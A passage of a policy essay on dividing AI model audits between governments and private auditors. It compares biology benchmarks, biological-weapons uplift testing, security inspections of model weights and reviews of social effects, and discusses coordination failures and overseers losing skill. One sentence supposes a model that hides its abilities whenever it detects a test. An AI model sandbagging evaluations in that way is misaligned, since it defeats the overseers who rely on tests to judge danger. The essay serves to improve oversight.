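| Biological-weapons test | Public body or experts it appoints, with the developer's help | Public body or experts it appoints | Private lead auditor with a biosafety subcontractor |
| Security inspection | Private auditor, with public inspectors for secret parts | Private auditor or public body, depending on secrecy | Private security firm working with the lead auditor |
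| Review of social effects | Appointed researchers, using the developer's data | Public body or appointed researchers | Private auditor, for harms linked directly to the chatbot |

#### The benchmark

In one test, a chatbot answers 2,000 biology questions and software marks the answers. The test requires no access to the model's internals, and another firm could repeat it in a day. Both proposals assign it to a private auditor, and a government seems to have little reason to run it instead.

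#### The biological-weapons test

Virologists spend weeks trying to get useful help from a version of the model without safeguards. Stein and colleagues suggest that the team could combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff would help get the model to perform at its best, but they should probably leave before the others judge the results.

Under the private plan, a lead auditor would hire the virologists. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a whole level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more. At AVERI's cost per person, $1 million pays for about two people for a year. That is close to the bottom of the range that experts gave Stein and colleagues for testing a very dangerous model. Either Brundage and colleagues expect the work to be easier, or the audit would include less of it.

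The state is the better choice for this test if it has competent virologists and knows something about real weapons programmes. If it has neither, it could appoint and pay a private team, which would also satisfy the rule.

#### The security inspection

In a security audit, inspectors try to break into the developer's systems and find out who could copy the model's weights. Private companies already do this work for banks and software firms, so both proposals use them. Stein and colleagues are a little inconsistent in recommending a private market for most AI security audits, since they describe the information in these audits as sensitive, partly because of its importance to national security.

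Splitting the inspection would deal with this. A private firm could assess the threat from ordinary criminals, and a government team could assess the threat from foreign spies. Brundage and colleagues point out that a simulation of a powerful state's attack might fail where a real attack would succeed. An intelligence agency is more likely than a private firm to know what such a state can do.

#### The review of social effects

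Researchers ask whether heavy users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and how it responds to people who talk about harming themselves. Stein and colleagues' two main recommendations don't cover these questions, but their three steps do. The risks are uncertain and the methods aren't standard, so the developer shouldn't pick the reviewer. The review needs records of how people use the chatbot but not its weights, so university researchers appointed by a public body would suit it well.

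The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover dependence and self-harm, but not broader changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Someone else would have to study those changes.

The hardest problem is that most of the evidence appears only after release. A trial with a few thousand volunteers might find common problems, but dependence could take months to develop. Kalkar and colleagues add that information about real use often belongs to the organisations that adopt a product, and that in many cases nobody collects it. Reviewers would therefore need a right to usage data after release, whoever employs them.

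### Who answers for the whole release?

Even if each tester does a good job, the release could still be a mistake. Suppose the virologists find that the chatbot's safeguards work, but that the version without them is dangerous. They conclude that the release is acceptable only if the chance of someone stealing the weights is below 1% a year. The security firm doesn't know this and passes any developer whose chance is below 5%. It estimates 3%, so the developer passes. Both reports are favourable, and nobody notices that the release should be stopped because the security firm's estimate is above the virologists' limit.

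Brundage and colleagues call errors like this "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They propose a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists, sees the security findings and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. They would consider making lead auditors sign their findings, because this has improved audits in finance.

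If a government ran the biological-weapons test, a private lead auditor might not be allowed to read the results. A public body can receive a private firm's security report, but it can't always share classified findings with the firm. So if the work is divided as Stein and colleagues propose, the public body should probably combine the results. It would then be responsible for gaps between the tests, including tests it didn't run.

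Whoever leads the testing also needs a right to the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency couldn't provide it reliably, completely or on time, which hampered later audits. The contract for each test should therefore specify which records the tester must keep and who can demand them.

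### Doing the same work twice

If a public body and a private auditor both test a model for the same danger, the developer has to prepare the model twice and answer two sets of questions. If release is only a few weeks away, that could leave less time for each test.

But some tests are worth repeating. Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If half of each tester's misses have a shared cause, such as a model that hides its abilities whenever it detects a test, the chance rises to about 11%. A second test is therefore most useful when the testers use different methods. A second test makes sense for biological weapons, where one missed danger could kill thousands of people, but it would be a waste for the benchmark.

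Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel of licensed auditors who took no part in the original test. This avoids repeating every test, but it mainly helps when an auditor reports a problem, because a developer has no reason to dispute a report that misses a danger. A government would also have to select some favourable reports for review.

Testers can also avoid duplicating work when they develop tests. Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways to develop a test. The government can write it alone, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside group or leave it to an AI company. They recommend first asking who is capable of developing a particular test and then who is suitable. For example, a university could write the biology benchmark with a grant, while a government and a contractor wrote the weapons test together. Several testers could then use each test.

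Oversight by a single body would help keep the results comparable. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body that would set standards for evaluations, vet private evaluators, and check the methods and results of tests by developers, private firms and the EU's AI Office. The AI Office's tests would then get the same scrutiny as a private firm's, which is useful because government testers can make mistakes too.

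### Overseers who stop testing

Supervisors who never run tests can lose the skill to judge them. Brundage and colleagues warn in their account of the 737 MAX that overseers without their own technical experts can become "rubber stamps". They also say that government agencies can't match private salaries, and treat this as a reason to have private auditors. But the agencies supervising those auditors would have the same problem.

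They propose giving oversight to a non-profit body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would approve its standards, but it could pay staff more than a government agency can. This would probably improve oversight. The proposal also weakens the case for private testing, because a public-interest body that can afford experts to inspect audits could afford experts to run some of them.

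State institutes that audit some models themselves, as Stein and colleagues recommend, would keep their skills as long as they kept testing. But agencies in several of the older industries gradually handed the work over, and in aviation they handed over too much.

Before handing over a test to private auditors, a government could require them to run it on several models that its own institute had already tested, without seeing the institute's results, and reach the same conclusions. After the handover, the institute would keep running the test on some new releases. This would cost more than full delegation, but the institute would keep staff who know how to run the test, and it could take the work back if the private auditors became careless.
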